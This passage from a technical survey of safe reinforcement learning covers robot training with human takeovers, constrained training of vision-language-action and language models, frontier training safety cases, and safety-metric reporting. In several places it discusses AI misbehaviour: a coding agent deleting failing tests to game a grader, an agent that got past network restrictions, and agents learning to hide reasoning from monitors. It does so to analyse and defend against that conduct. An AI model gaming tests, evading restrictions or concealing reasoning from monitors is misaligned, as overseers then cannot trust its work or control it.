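For comparison, the researchers trained clones on a similar number of demonstrations and corrections. These are four of their tasks, with 100 test trials each:

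| Task | Clone: success | HIL-SERL: success | Clone: seconds | HIL-SERL: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial on all its tasks, though 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. It took 5.4 seconds on average across the tasks, compared with 9.6 for the cloned policies, because discounting the reward favors finishing sooner. Training on the timing belt task took six hours.

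Takeovers mattered most for tasks that require constant adjustment. When the robot trained with 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard. It still flipped an object in a pan every time, so a team may not need takeovers for a quick movement like that.

Another comparison method, DAPG, kept the policy's actions close to those in 200 demonstrations. It succeeded in 8% of memory card trials and 18% of dashboard trials. These results again suggest that staying close to an imperfect demonstrator limits the learner.

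Human corrections are often wrong. In a study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. HIL-SERL can tolerate some bad corrections because Q-values determine which actions the policy prefers, but they may still slow it down. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a separate Lagrange multiplier in each state to learn from imperfect corrections. It reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a takeover as a sign of what the person prefers instead of copying the person's actions.

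### AutoSERL: three rules from one demonstration

Supervising a robot for hours is tiring and expensive. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the supervisor with a script called AutoSERL. AutoSERL builds on HIL-SERL's predecessor, SERL, which learns from demonstrations but has no takeovers.

An operator records one demonstration and marks two points on it. The first is a safe place to retreat to, and the second is where the robot is in stable contact with the object, such as the socket. AutoSERL then applies three rules:

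1. **Guidance within a sliding window.** The window is a short stretch of the demonstrated path, and it moves forward one point per time step. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, a motion planner moves it to within 5 mm of that point. The script skips this if the point lies behind the robot. A robot that hovers in one place eventually falls more than 2 cm behind the window, and the planner moves it forward.
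2. **Recovery when stuck.** The script tracks the nearest point on the whole path. If this has moved less than 5 mm in 20 steps and lies between the two marked points, the robot is probably jammed. The planner takes it back to the first marked point and replays the demonstration up to the second.
3. **An end to guidance.** Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions in an episode, the script switches off all guidance for good.

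The steps from automatic takeovers go into both buffers, as human corrections do in HIL-SERL.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on two robot arms. SERL and HIL-SERL each had 20 demonstrations per task. SERL trained for the same time as AutoSERL, and the last column shows how long HIL-SERL needed to succeed in all 50 trials.

| Task | AutoSERL: training time | AutoSERL: successes | SERL: successes | HIL-SERL: time to 50 of 50 |
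|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 min | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 6 min |
| Plug insertion | 8 min | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 8 min |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 48 min |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 min | 50 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 70 min |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 45 min |

AutoSERL was at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. The HIL-SERL times depend on how skilfully the operator intervened, so a different operator might have narrowed the gap. The starting positions were also fixed, which suits a script that follows one path. AutoSERL still did better than SERL when the researchers varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm in each direction, but they left the guidance on throughout training. A person still had to label each attempt as a success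 or failure.

Without the recovery rule, the robot learned less well than with SERL on the two insertion tasks, because the window sometimes guided it into a position where it was about to jam. On the drawer task, guidance that never ended helped at first, but performance later declined. This is the same problem as with EGPO's teacher, and the third rule is a simple way to avoid it.

To test whether the robot improves on its demonstration, Liu and colleagues recorded a deliberately inefficient plug insertion that took 99 steps. The trained policy completed the task in 54, but the comparison covers a single run on one task. HIL-SERL's shorter times on many tasks are stronger evidence that a robot can outperform the people who correct it.

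### No safety budget

Neither HIL-SERL nor AutoSERL states a safety budget or a bound on violations. In HIL-SERL, a low-level controller restricts the robot's commands during contact, and the rest of the protection depends on the operator. If an untrained robot makes one dangerous move per attempt, an operator who catches 95% of such moves allows 0.05 accidents per attempt, which would just meet the budget in the room with three routes. An operator who catches 90% allows twice as many. Nobody knows the real percentage in advance, and it probably falls as the operator tires. Reaction time matters too, because a gripper moving at half a metre per second covers 20 cm in the 0.4 seconds before someone reacts.

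AutoSERL reacts immediately but doesn't detect obstacles, so it relies on the demonstration having kept clear of them. Because the gripper can stray 2 cm before the first rule applies, it could hit an object 1 cm from the path without triggering a takeover. The rule also excludes points behind the robot, so a robot that gets ahead of the window and then veers off may get no correction.

The researchers set the thresholds by hand. The same values worked on all six tasks, but performance on plug insertion fell when they raised or lowered either distance threshold. A task on a different scale would probably need new values.

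### Learning to predict failures

A robot can also learn when to override its own actions. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Its method, FARL, needs three kinds of recording: successful runs, escapes from near-failures, and failures. To record failures on a real arm, an operator deliberately steered the robot into likely ones. Making all the recordings took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

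FARL trains a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model on these recordings. It switches between the two policies as Recovery RL does, but estimates the risk by simulating the next few steps in the world model. On four simulated tasks, replacing the simulation with Recovery RL's estimate increased the number of episodes with failures by 14% to 92%.

In three tasks on the real arm, with 50 training episodes each, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures than the same learner without protection. In simulation the average reduction was 43.6%. FARL doesn't limit the number of failures, and about 880 to 3,400 simulated episodes per million steps still failed.

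Li and colleagues also prove that replacing risky actions improves learning, but they assume that safe actions earn more reward on average than risky ones. This assumption is reasonable if a failure ruins the task, but it is false in the room with three routes, where the short route is both the most dangerous and the most rewarding.

*UniIntervene* (2026) argues that the main problem in training real robots is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. Its model detects when progress is stalling and steers the robot towards promising states from earlier takeovers. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also learns during training when to hand control back. It averaged 89.67% success on five real tasks with 0.77% human intervention. On one task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%.

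Such systems could free an operator from most routine corrections. But Liu and colleagues point out that learned recovery can be much less reliable for failures unlike those in its training data. An operator who steps in less than 1% of the time may also be slower to notice such a failure.

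## Applying these methods to large pretrained models

Large pretrained models also begin by imitating imperfect demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. Their demonstrations are an enormous collection of human data that varies widely in quality. A language model, for instance, learns from both correct and incorrect proofs, and from both secure and insecure code.

Several parts of the earlier methods have direct counterparts in large pretrained models. The model trained by imitation is the starting policy. Developers can use the KL divergence to measure how far further training has moved the model from that policy, and they can train a second network to estimate a safety cost.

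The safety proofs require a dynamics model with a known error bound and a fallback policy that is certain to be safe, and developers usually have neither. Nobody has such a bound for a video model of a kitchen, let alone for a model of how people will respond to an agent's emails. Stopping can be unsafe as a fallback when a robot arm is holding a hot pan or a software agent is halfway through moving a database. Resets are also a problem, because an agent can't unsend a message the way a simulated robot can return to its starting position after a collision.

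### Training a robot policy inside a video model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. *SafeDojo* (2026) improves a model of this kind under a CMDP, entirely inside a learned world model that predicts video:

1. The policy starts from a camera image and an instruction and tries 16 imagined runs. For every eight actions, the world model predicts the next eight video frames.
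2. One network scores each frame for task success. Another, the safety head, uses the world model's internal state and the next eight actions to predict the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.
3. A run's reward is its average success score. Its safety cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
4. The algorithm standardises rewards and costs separately across the 16 runs, then scores each run as A_r − ηA_c, where η is the Lagrange multiplier. Training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely.
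5. If the average cost is above the budget of 0.2, η rises. Otherwise it falls.

The update adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers also use for language models. It compares runs with one another, so it needs no value function.

Averaging the 16 riskiest steps can hide a short collision. If a run has a contact probability of 0.9 at two steps and 0.05 at all the others, its cost is (2 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.05)/16 ≈ 0.16. This is within the budget, although the arm almost certainly hits something.

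The multiplier also has little time to adjust, because it changes by only 0.05 times the excess cost and training lasts for only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, 38% of runs succeeded without a collision when η started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6. The designer therefore still has to find a good weight by trial and error, which a Lagrange multiplier ought to make unnecessary.

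SafeVLA (2025) also treats the problem as a CMDP but is model-free, so it has to learn from runs in which the arm actually hits something. *SafeDojo* compares the two with several other methods on simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target object, and on a real arm. All the methods started from the same policy, cloned from collision-free demonstrations. The collision rates in the table are averages over the 16 simulated tasks.

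| Method | Simulation: success | Simulation: success without collision | Simulation: runs with a collision | Real arm: success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 52% | 39% | 36% | 10% |
| AEGIS (filters the clone's actions) | 32% | 29% | 19% | 16% |
| WMPO (world model, no constraint) | 61% | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| SafeVLA | 54% | 45% | 29% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 53% | 27% | 70% |

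The cloned policy was trained only on collision-free runs, but it hit something in more than a third of its own runs. SafeDojo had the highest rate of success without collision, 8.25 percentage points above SafeVLA, mostly because it completed more tasks. Its collision rate was only 1.5 points lower than SafeVLA's. In a second set of simulated tasks, with obstacles in places that neither method had trained on, the two had nearly the same rate of success without collision, and SafeVLA had slightly fewer collisions. AEGIS avoided obstacles best but often failed to complete the task.

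The result on the real arm is more impressive. SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 18 for SafeVLA. Its real-robot training data consisted of 50 safe demonstrations per task, and all the collision examples came from simulation, 750 for each group of four tasks. Simulation is therefore a practical source of the collisions that careful demonstrations rarely contain, though each of the five real tasks had only ten trials, and the comparison comes from SafeDojo's own paper.

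The safety head's accuracy doesn't show that the constraint holds. Given one step with contact and one without, the head gave the higher probability to the step with contact 91% to 97% of the time. But that score measures ranking, not calibration. If the head halved all its probabilities, the ranking would stay the same, but a run with a predicted cost of 0.3 would drop to 0.15 and fall within the budget of 0.2. At the end of training the average predicted cost was 0.10, half the budget, but *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this does not establish that the original constraint holds in deployment. The labels also record only whether contact occurred, so a light touch counts the same as a hard blow.

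Errors in the world model add to this uncertainty. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic video can hide incorrect physics, and that a policy trained in imagination may keep the model's biases even after it stops using the model. An engineer who watches the imagined runs may therefore miss the errors in the physics.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next word or piece of a word. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, which is behaviour cloning. Developers then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a reward model on them, much as T-REX learns a reward from ranked runs. Finally, reinforcement learning maximises

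E[ r(x, y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_start),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_start is the fine-tuned model and β is the weight on the penalty. The penalty has a purpose similar to the uncertainty penalty in MOPO. The reward model is most reliable for answers like those that people compared, so the language model should not stray too far from them.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

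π(y|x) is proportional to π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

The KL-regularized objective has no term for harm. Suppose a coding agent can delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The starting model does this 0.1% of the time, and deleting the test earns 2 points more reward because the grader only checks that no test fails. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.5, the best policy deletes the test about 5% of the time.

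The average divergence can also stay small when training makes a rare disaster much more likely. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives the agent an opportunity to wipe a customer's database. The starting model does so in 0.1% of those tasks, and the trained model does so in all of them. The divergence on those tasks is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the two models behave identically on all other tasks, the average divergence is only about 0.0007. Yet over a million tasks, the expected number of wiped databases rises from 0.1 to 100.

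Staying close to the starting model doesn't help if that model is unsafe. If it leaks a password in 5% of tasks, a policy with zero divergence leaks it just as often. Cutting the leaks to 0.1% requires a divergence of about 0.046, 67 times as large as the change that wiped the databases, so the penalty is far larger for this repair than for that damage. Unlike a fixed KL penalty, SPACE's adjustable distance addresses this problem.

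Some developers drop the penalty. SafeDojo sets the penalty's weight to zero and relies on clipping, which removes the incentive to raise an action's probability by more than 28% in one update. Clipping doesn't limit the total change over many updates, so an action whose probability grew by 28% at every update would be about 140 times as likely after 20 updates.

### Adding a learned safety cost

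Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains language models under an explicit constraint. People compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then maximised reward while using a Lagrange multiplier to constrain the average cost. After they applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, human raters found its answers more helpful and less harmful.

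The constraint limits average cost, so a model can satisfy it and still give some harmful answers. The scoring makes this worse. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If a harmless answer has a cost of −1 and a dangerous one has a cost of 9, a model that gives dangerous answers 10% of the time has an average cost of zero.

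SafeVLA and SafeDojo suggest that constrained training can also work for large robot policies, but they are weaker evidence about language models. A simulator can record with certainty that an arm touched a box, but nothing detects bad medical advice with the same certainty. A language model may learn to write harmful answers that the cost model misclassifies as harmless.

### Safety cases for training runs

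A chatbot can produce dangerous answers during training without hurting anybody, because the answers go only to the cost model and perhaps a few researchers. An agent that runs code and uses online services can do damage in any training episode. OpenAI gave this kind of risk as its reason for a two-week pause in August 2026, saying that internal development and testing become riskier as models become more capable. In September it stopped a training run after an agent got past its network restrictions. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October with additional safeguards.

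Without a calibrated model or a certified fallback, a developer can't prove that such a run will be safe. A safety case is a less formal alternative. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace it to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers make such a case for development, including training, as well as for deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development only for models that reached its "Critical" level of capability.

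OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard for the safety argument to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

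The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* call for evidence about three layers of protection: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, alignment training should avoid rewarding agents for cheating, which means finding and repairing faulty tasks before the agent learns to exploit them. Automated graders should not see the agent's written reasoning. Otherwise, the agent could learn to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning while still taking the harmful action, and monitors would lose a useful warning.

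Monitoring needs high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all harmful actions, but these are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose an agent takes 10 million actions, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful actions misses one. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and staff may start to dismiss its alerts. The guidelines require an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The pause is a simple fallback policy, though it can't reverse harm done before the alert.

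The operational rules are meant to stop a team from approving its own training run too easily. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another employee must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it must investigate the cause and publish its conclusions.

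By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as part of its process and acknowledging that the new requirements slowed releases. The company also brought in outside assessors. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
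- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims are specific enough for evidence to contradict them, which is much of what makes a safety case useful. The assessors may not be able to publish all of that evidence, because OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed an industry-wide rule requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. The company's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does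 not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore become much more capable through reinforcement learning without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that they rely on lists of risks, which can omit harms just as a safety cost can. He also wants attempts to cause harm to count as incidents even if a safeguard blocks them. This is sensible because blocked attempts show what the agent would do if the safeguard failed.

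People also disagree about how much harm a training run should be allowed to cause. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a laboratory should train only if it can guarantee that its agents won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. In a CMDP, that would be a safety budget of zero. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage were bounded and OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not if it might be catastrophic. His position requires estimating the worst case, which is much harder for an agent on other people's computers than for a toy car among rubber tyres.

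## Measuring improvement and safety

A claim that an agent improved safely on its demonstrations combines two claims, one about performance and one about harm. How well the evidence supports them depends on what the researchers counted, in which phases of training, and how many times they repeated the experiment.

### What to report

Researchers should compare the agent's return with both the average demonstration and the best one that met the safety constraint. Suppose ten demonstrations take 20, 24, 30, 32, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 steps, an average of 34. An agent that takes 22 steps is far better than the average but worse than the best demonstration, which the robot could have replayed. In the knot-tying experiment, SAVED probably beat the best demonstration as well as the average. Thananjeyan and colleagues made their 100 demonstrations by adding a little noise to hand-coded movements,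 so the best was probably close to the average of 34 steps, and SAVED's slowest final trial took 25.

Evaluations should count violations in every phase, including any data collection before training. They can easily leave out ActSafe's 200,000 initial steps, in which safety did not count, or the failures that FARL's operators caused on purpose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a measure of safety during learning should cover all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate test runs. They recommend the cost rate, the average safety cost per step over all of training.

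A long training run can make the cost rate look better than it should. If an agent has 100 collisions in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, its cost rate is 1 in 10,000 after a million steps and 1 in 100,000 after ten million, though the number of collisions is the same. The total number of violations favors short runs, because an agent that stops training early has had less time to cause harm. It helps to report both, along with the agent's return at the time they were measured.

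The largest cost in any episode measures the worst outcome observed, but it depends on the number of episodes tested. If one episode in 1,000 ends in a severe crash, there is a 10% chance of seeing a crash in 100 episodes and a 95% chance in 3,000. A method tested on more episodes may therefore look more dangerous.

A falling number of takeovers may mean that the robot has improved, or that its supervisor has become tired or more tolerant. A takeover can last half a second or half a minute, so the share of time under human control also matters. Each takeover may have prevented an accident, so an accident-free record under supervision does not show what the robot would do alone.

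Finally, a claim such as "learned in 50 episodes" is hard to interpret without knowing how much data, time and prior knowledge the method used. For example, SAVED used 100 demonstrations in addition to its hour of training on the robot, and SOOPER's race car started with a working policy from a simulator.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

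p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. SAVED's 20 successful knots out of 20 are therefore compatible with a policy that fails about one knot in eight. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure, or about six hours at the pace of SAVED's training runs, which took a little over a minute each. With one failure, it would take 473 trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 25 days of continuous running.

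The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Twenty trials from the same starting position provide no evidence about a different one. It also assumes that the team chose the policy and the number of trials in advance. A policy with a true failure rate of 10% has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. If a team tests five such policies and reports only one that had no failures, it has a 48% chance of finding at least one to report.

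These bounds also apply only to the policy the team tested. To judge the training method, researchers have to repeat the training, and each repetition counts as one trial, however many test episodes follow it. If three training runs all produce safe policies, the method could still produce an unsafe one up to 63% of the time. With five such runs, the bound is 45%.

### Clean runs inside a planner

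The same arithmetic applies to the simulated runs a planner uses to check a plan. SAVED set the required probability β to 1 in its navigation tasks with obstacles, so the planner rejected an action sequence if any of its simulated runs collided. With 20 simulated runs per sequence, one might conclude that the chosen plan has a collision probability of at most 13.9%.

That conclusion is wrong because some sequences pass by luck. Suppose the planner tests 400 sequences, each with a true collision probability of 20%. Each has a 1.2% chance of passing, so about five will pass, all with a collision probability above the supposed bound. A better procedure is to choose a plan using one set of simulations and then check it on a fresh set. If 299 fresh runs produce no collisions, the 1% bound holds inside the model, but the model still has to pass the calibration tests described earlier.

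### Testing a new policy on old data

A team may prefer not to run a new policy at all until it has evidence that the policy is better. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, showed how to get this evidence from runs recorded under the old policy. Their method works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
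2. Use the training set to find one promising new policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the new policy's return, which should be correct with probability 1 − δ.
4. Deploy the new policy if the bound is at least as high as a chosen baseline, usually the old policy's estimated return. Otherwise keep the old policy.

The split serves the same purpose as the planner's fresh simulations. If the team tested two candidates on the same data, and each had a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passed wrongly could be as high as 10%.

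Step 3 uses importance sampling, which reweights each recorded run by how much more likely it would be under the new policy:

weight = Π π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t), multiplied over all steps t.

The average of weight × return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return if the old policy has some chance of taking each action the new one might take.

In the log of 100 crossings of the room, 60 take the detour, 38 the middle route and two the short one. For simplicity, we treat the choice of route as a single action. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so here the detour scores 0, the middle route 0.57 and the short route 1. The old policy averages 0.24.

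For a new policy that always takes the middle route, each middle crossing has weight 1/0.38, or about 2.6, and the others have weight zero. The estimated score is 0.57, and a standard t-test gives a 95% lower bound of 0.45. The bound is above 0.24, so the robot can switch. For a policy that always takes the short route, each of the two short crossings has weight 50. The estimated score is a perfect 1, but the lower bound is −0.17, so the robot keeps its old policy.

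Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the bound. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but is very cautious. A t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is reasonable with many runs. A bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average could vary. On a simulated task in which a car must drive out of a valley, the concentration inequality needed 900 runs to approve an improvement, or 400 with a search that kept the new policy close to the old one. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. The method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the permitted 5%.

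The guarantee applies to one round of improvement. The original paper stated that the chance of any mistake over k rounds was at most 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad deployment in ten rounds can be up to 50%. A team that wants at most a 5% chance over all ten rounds has to set δ to 0.005 in each round.

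The estimate of the baseline can also be wrong. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the bootstrap to apply the same rule to a driving policy, and compares the new policy's lower bound with an estimate of the current policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, the new policy can pass and still be worse than the current one.

### Long tasks and unfamiliar actions

Importance sampling becomes unreliable on long tasks because the weights multiply. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each step multiplies the weight by either 1.2 or 0.8. After many steps, a few runs have enormous weights and the rest barely affect the estimate. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of runs is to divide the actual number by the average squared weight, which here is 1.04^T for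 a task of T steps. For 1,000 recorded runs, the effective number is about 264 on a 34-step task, 20 on a 100-step task and less than one on a 300-step task.

The method also works poorly when the new policy does something the old one never did. If the demonstrator always took the detour, every recorded crossing has a weight of zero for a policy that takes the middle route. The estimated score is then zero and the robot never switches, which is frustrating but safe. However, the same formula also gives a collision probability of zero, which makes the new policy look perfectly safe. The team should instead estimate the probability of crossing without a collision, because missing data make that estimate too low.

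Even with data on the middle route, the log can justify the claim that the route is faster but not that it is safe enough. If all 38 middle crossings in the log were free of collisions, the t-test gives a lower bound of 79% on the probability of a clean crossing, so the collision rate could be as high as 21%. Counting the clean crossings directly gives an upper bound of 7.6% on the collision rate, which is still above the budget of 5%.

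Human demonstrations add another difficulty because the formula needs the probability with which the demonstrator chose each action, and nobody records that for a person. A cloned policy can estimate these probabilities, but its errors also multiply over the run.

Later methods need less data but rely on more assumptions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) estimates the new policy's return with learned dynamics models and reports that this needs far less data than importance sampling, but its bounds are only approximate. *CoinDICE* (2020) estimates how often the new policy would visit each state and action, instead of multiplying importance weights along a run. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic, so researchers use normal approximations. These can be too optimistic when a rare accident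 is missing from the sample.

### The main test suites

Most of the simulated results in this field come from a few public test suites. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is one, designed for agents that must respect safety constraints while they train. It has 18 main environments, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path. Ray and colleagues, who introduced it, found that Constrained Policy Optimization did badly on it compared with Lagrangian methods, which agrees with the later evidence.

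Safety Gym depended on software whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt it on a current physics engine and added more robots, more realistic camera images and tasks with several agents. They ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments. These are the things that incur a safety cost:

| Element | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Entering a marked area |
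| Pillar | Touching a large fixed obstacle |
| Vase | Touching or moving a fragile object |
| Gremlin | Touching a moving object |
| Boundary wall | Leaving the safe area |
| Velocity limit | Moving too fast |

These costs measure rule-breaking more than physical harm. A robot that drives through a hazard continues undamaged, and none of the objects is a person. The race-car experiments came closer to measuring harm, because their cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions.

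The Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described in 2021, takes standard tasks such as walking or balancing a pole and adds problems that real machines have, including delays, sensor noise and altered physical properties. It also assigns a safety cost when the robot exceeds limits on quantities such as position or joint angle. The suite is useful for testing whether a policy still works when the dynamics change, as Wendl and colleagues did with SOOPER. But an engineer would still have to work out which violations would break a real joint.

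Neither suite supplies demonstrations. DSRL, the collection of logged runs that several of the offline methods used, fills part of this gap, but its logs come from trained policies, so they lack a human operator's hesitation, fatigue and changes of mind. Researchers can make the logs harder to learn from by removing runs. *FAWAC* (2024), for example, randomly removed 90% of the runs with a safety cost of 30 or less and set the limit at 20, which left few safe runs to imitate. This tests how well a method learns when good data is scarce, but not how it handles the other ways demonstrations can be imperfect.

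### How DSRL scores a policy

DSRL divides a policy's average safety cost per episode by the cost limit, and researchers usually call the policy safe if the result is at most 1. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows this practice, using three training runs with 20 test episodes each. If 57 of these 60 episodes had no cost and the other three had a cost of 190 each, the average would be 9.5, and the policy would count as safe under a limit of 10. The paper acknowledges that the score measures average cost, not whether the constraint holds in every state.

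The cost limit varies between papers. On one DSRL suite, the 2026 paper uses a limit of 5, while *FAWAC* uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 and reports the average score. A policy with a cost of 8 is therefore unsafe under the 2026 paper's limit but safe under all three of *FAWAC*'s. Averaging can also hide a failure. A policy whose cost is always 12 scores 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 at *FAWAC*'s three limits, which averages to 0.7 even though the policy exceeds the limit of 10.

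Returns have a similar problem. DSRL rescales them so that 0 is the lowest return and 1 the highest. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes these extremes from the task as a whole, because removing runs from a dataset would otherwise change the scale. The 2026 paper describes them as the extremes in the dataset. If the lowest return is 0, the best return for the task is 1,000, and the best run left in the dataset earned 500, a policy that earns 450 scores 0.45 on the task scale and 0.90 on the dataset scale. The run with the highest return may also have been unsafe, so a policy that scores below 1 may or may not have beaten the best safe demonstration.

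Results may not be comparable even when the tasks have the same name. Huang and colleagues changed the cameras and the information in the state when they tested SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium. They used the same settings for all their experiments, so their own comparison is fair, but an agent in another paper may have received less information.

### How reporting choices change the ranking

Researchers also summarise violations in different ways. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained each method three times. They treated every violation as a catastrophic failure, ending the run immediately and recording it as if it had taken the maximum number of steps. They reported the median, lowest and highest success rates across the three training runs. Wendl and colleagues used five random seeds and reported the largest safety cost at any point in training. Vignola and colleagues did much the same for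 SBSRL in simulation.

Suppose three methods each train for 1,000 episodes with a safety budget of 1 per episode. Method A has a cost of 15 in 5% of episodes and none in the rest. Method B has a cost of 0.9 in every episode. Method C has a cost of 20 in each of its first 100 episodes and none afterwards.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost during training | 0.75 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
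| Episodes with any cost | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Largest cost in an episode | 15 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Average cost after training | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0 |

Method A looks safest by the first two measures, B by the third and C by the last. If any contact could injure somebody, A is probably the best. If only a hard blow would do harm, B is better. C is acceptable only if it is trained where accidents can do no harm.

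Recording a violation as a very slow run can make a dangerous policy look better than a safe one. Suppose the limit is 50 steps and each violation is recorded as a 50-step run. A policy that breaks a constraint in 10% of runs and finishes the rest in 20 steps averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 steps. This is better than the score of a policy that always takes 24 steps and never breaks a constraint. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting how often each method satisfied the constraints.

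"Largest cost" can also be misleading. SOOPER's figure is the largest average cost over a batch of 128 runs, not the largest cost of a single run. If one run in a batch had a cost of 100 and the other 127 had a cost of zero, the average would be 0.78, which is within a budget of 1.

### A checklist

These questions are useful for judging a claim that a system improved safely on its demonstrations:

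1. Did the agent beat the best safe demonstration, or only the average one? Did both start from the same positions and have to complete the whole task?
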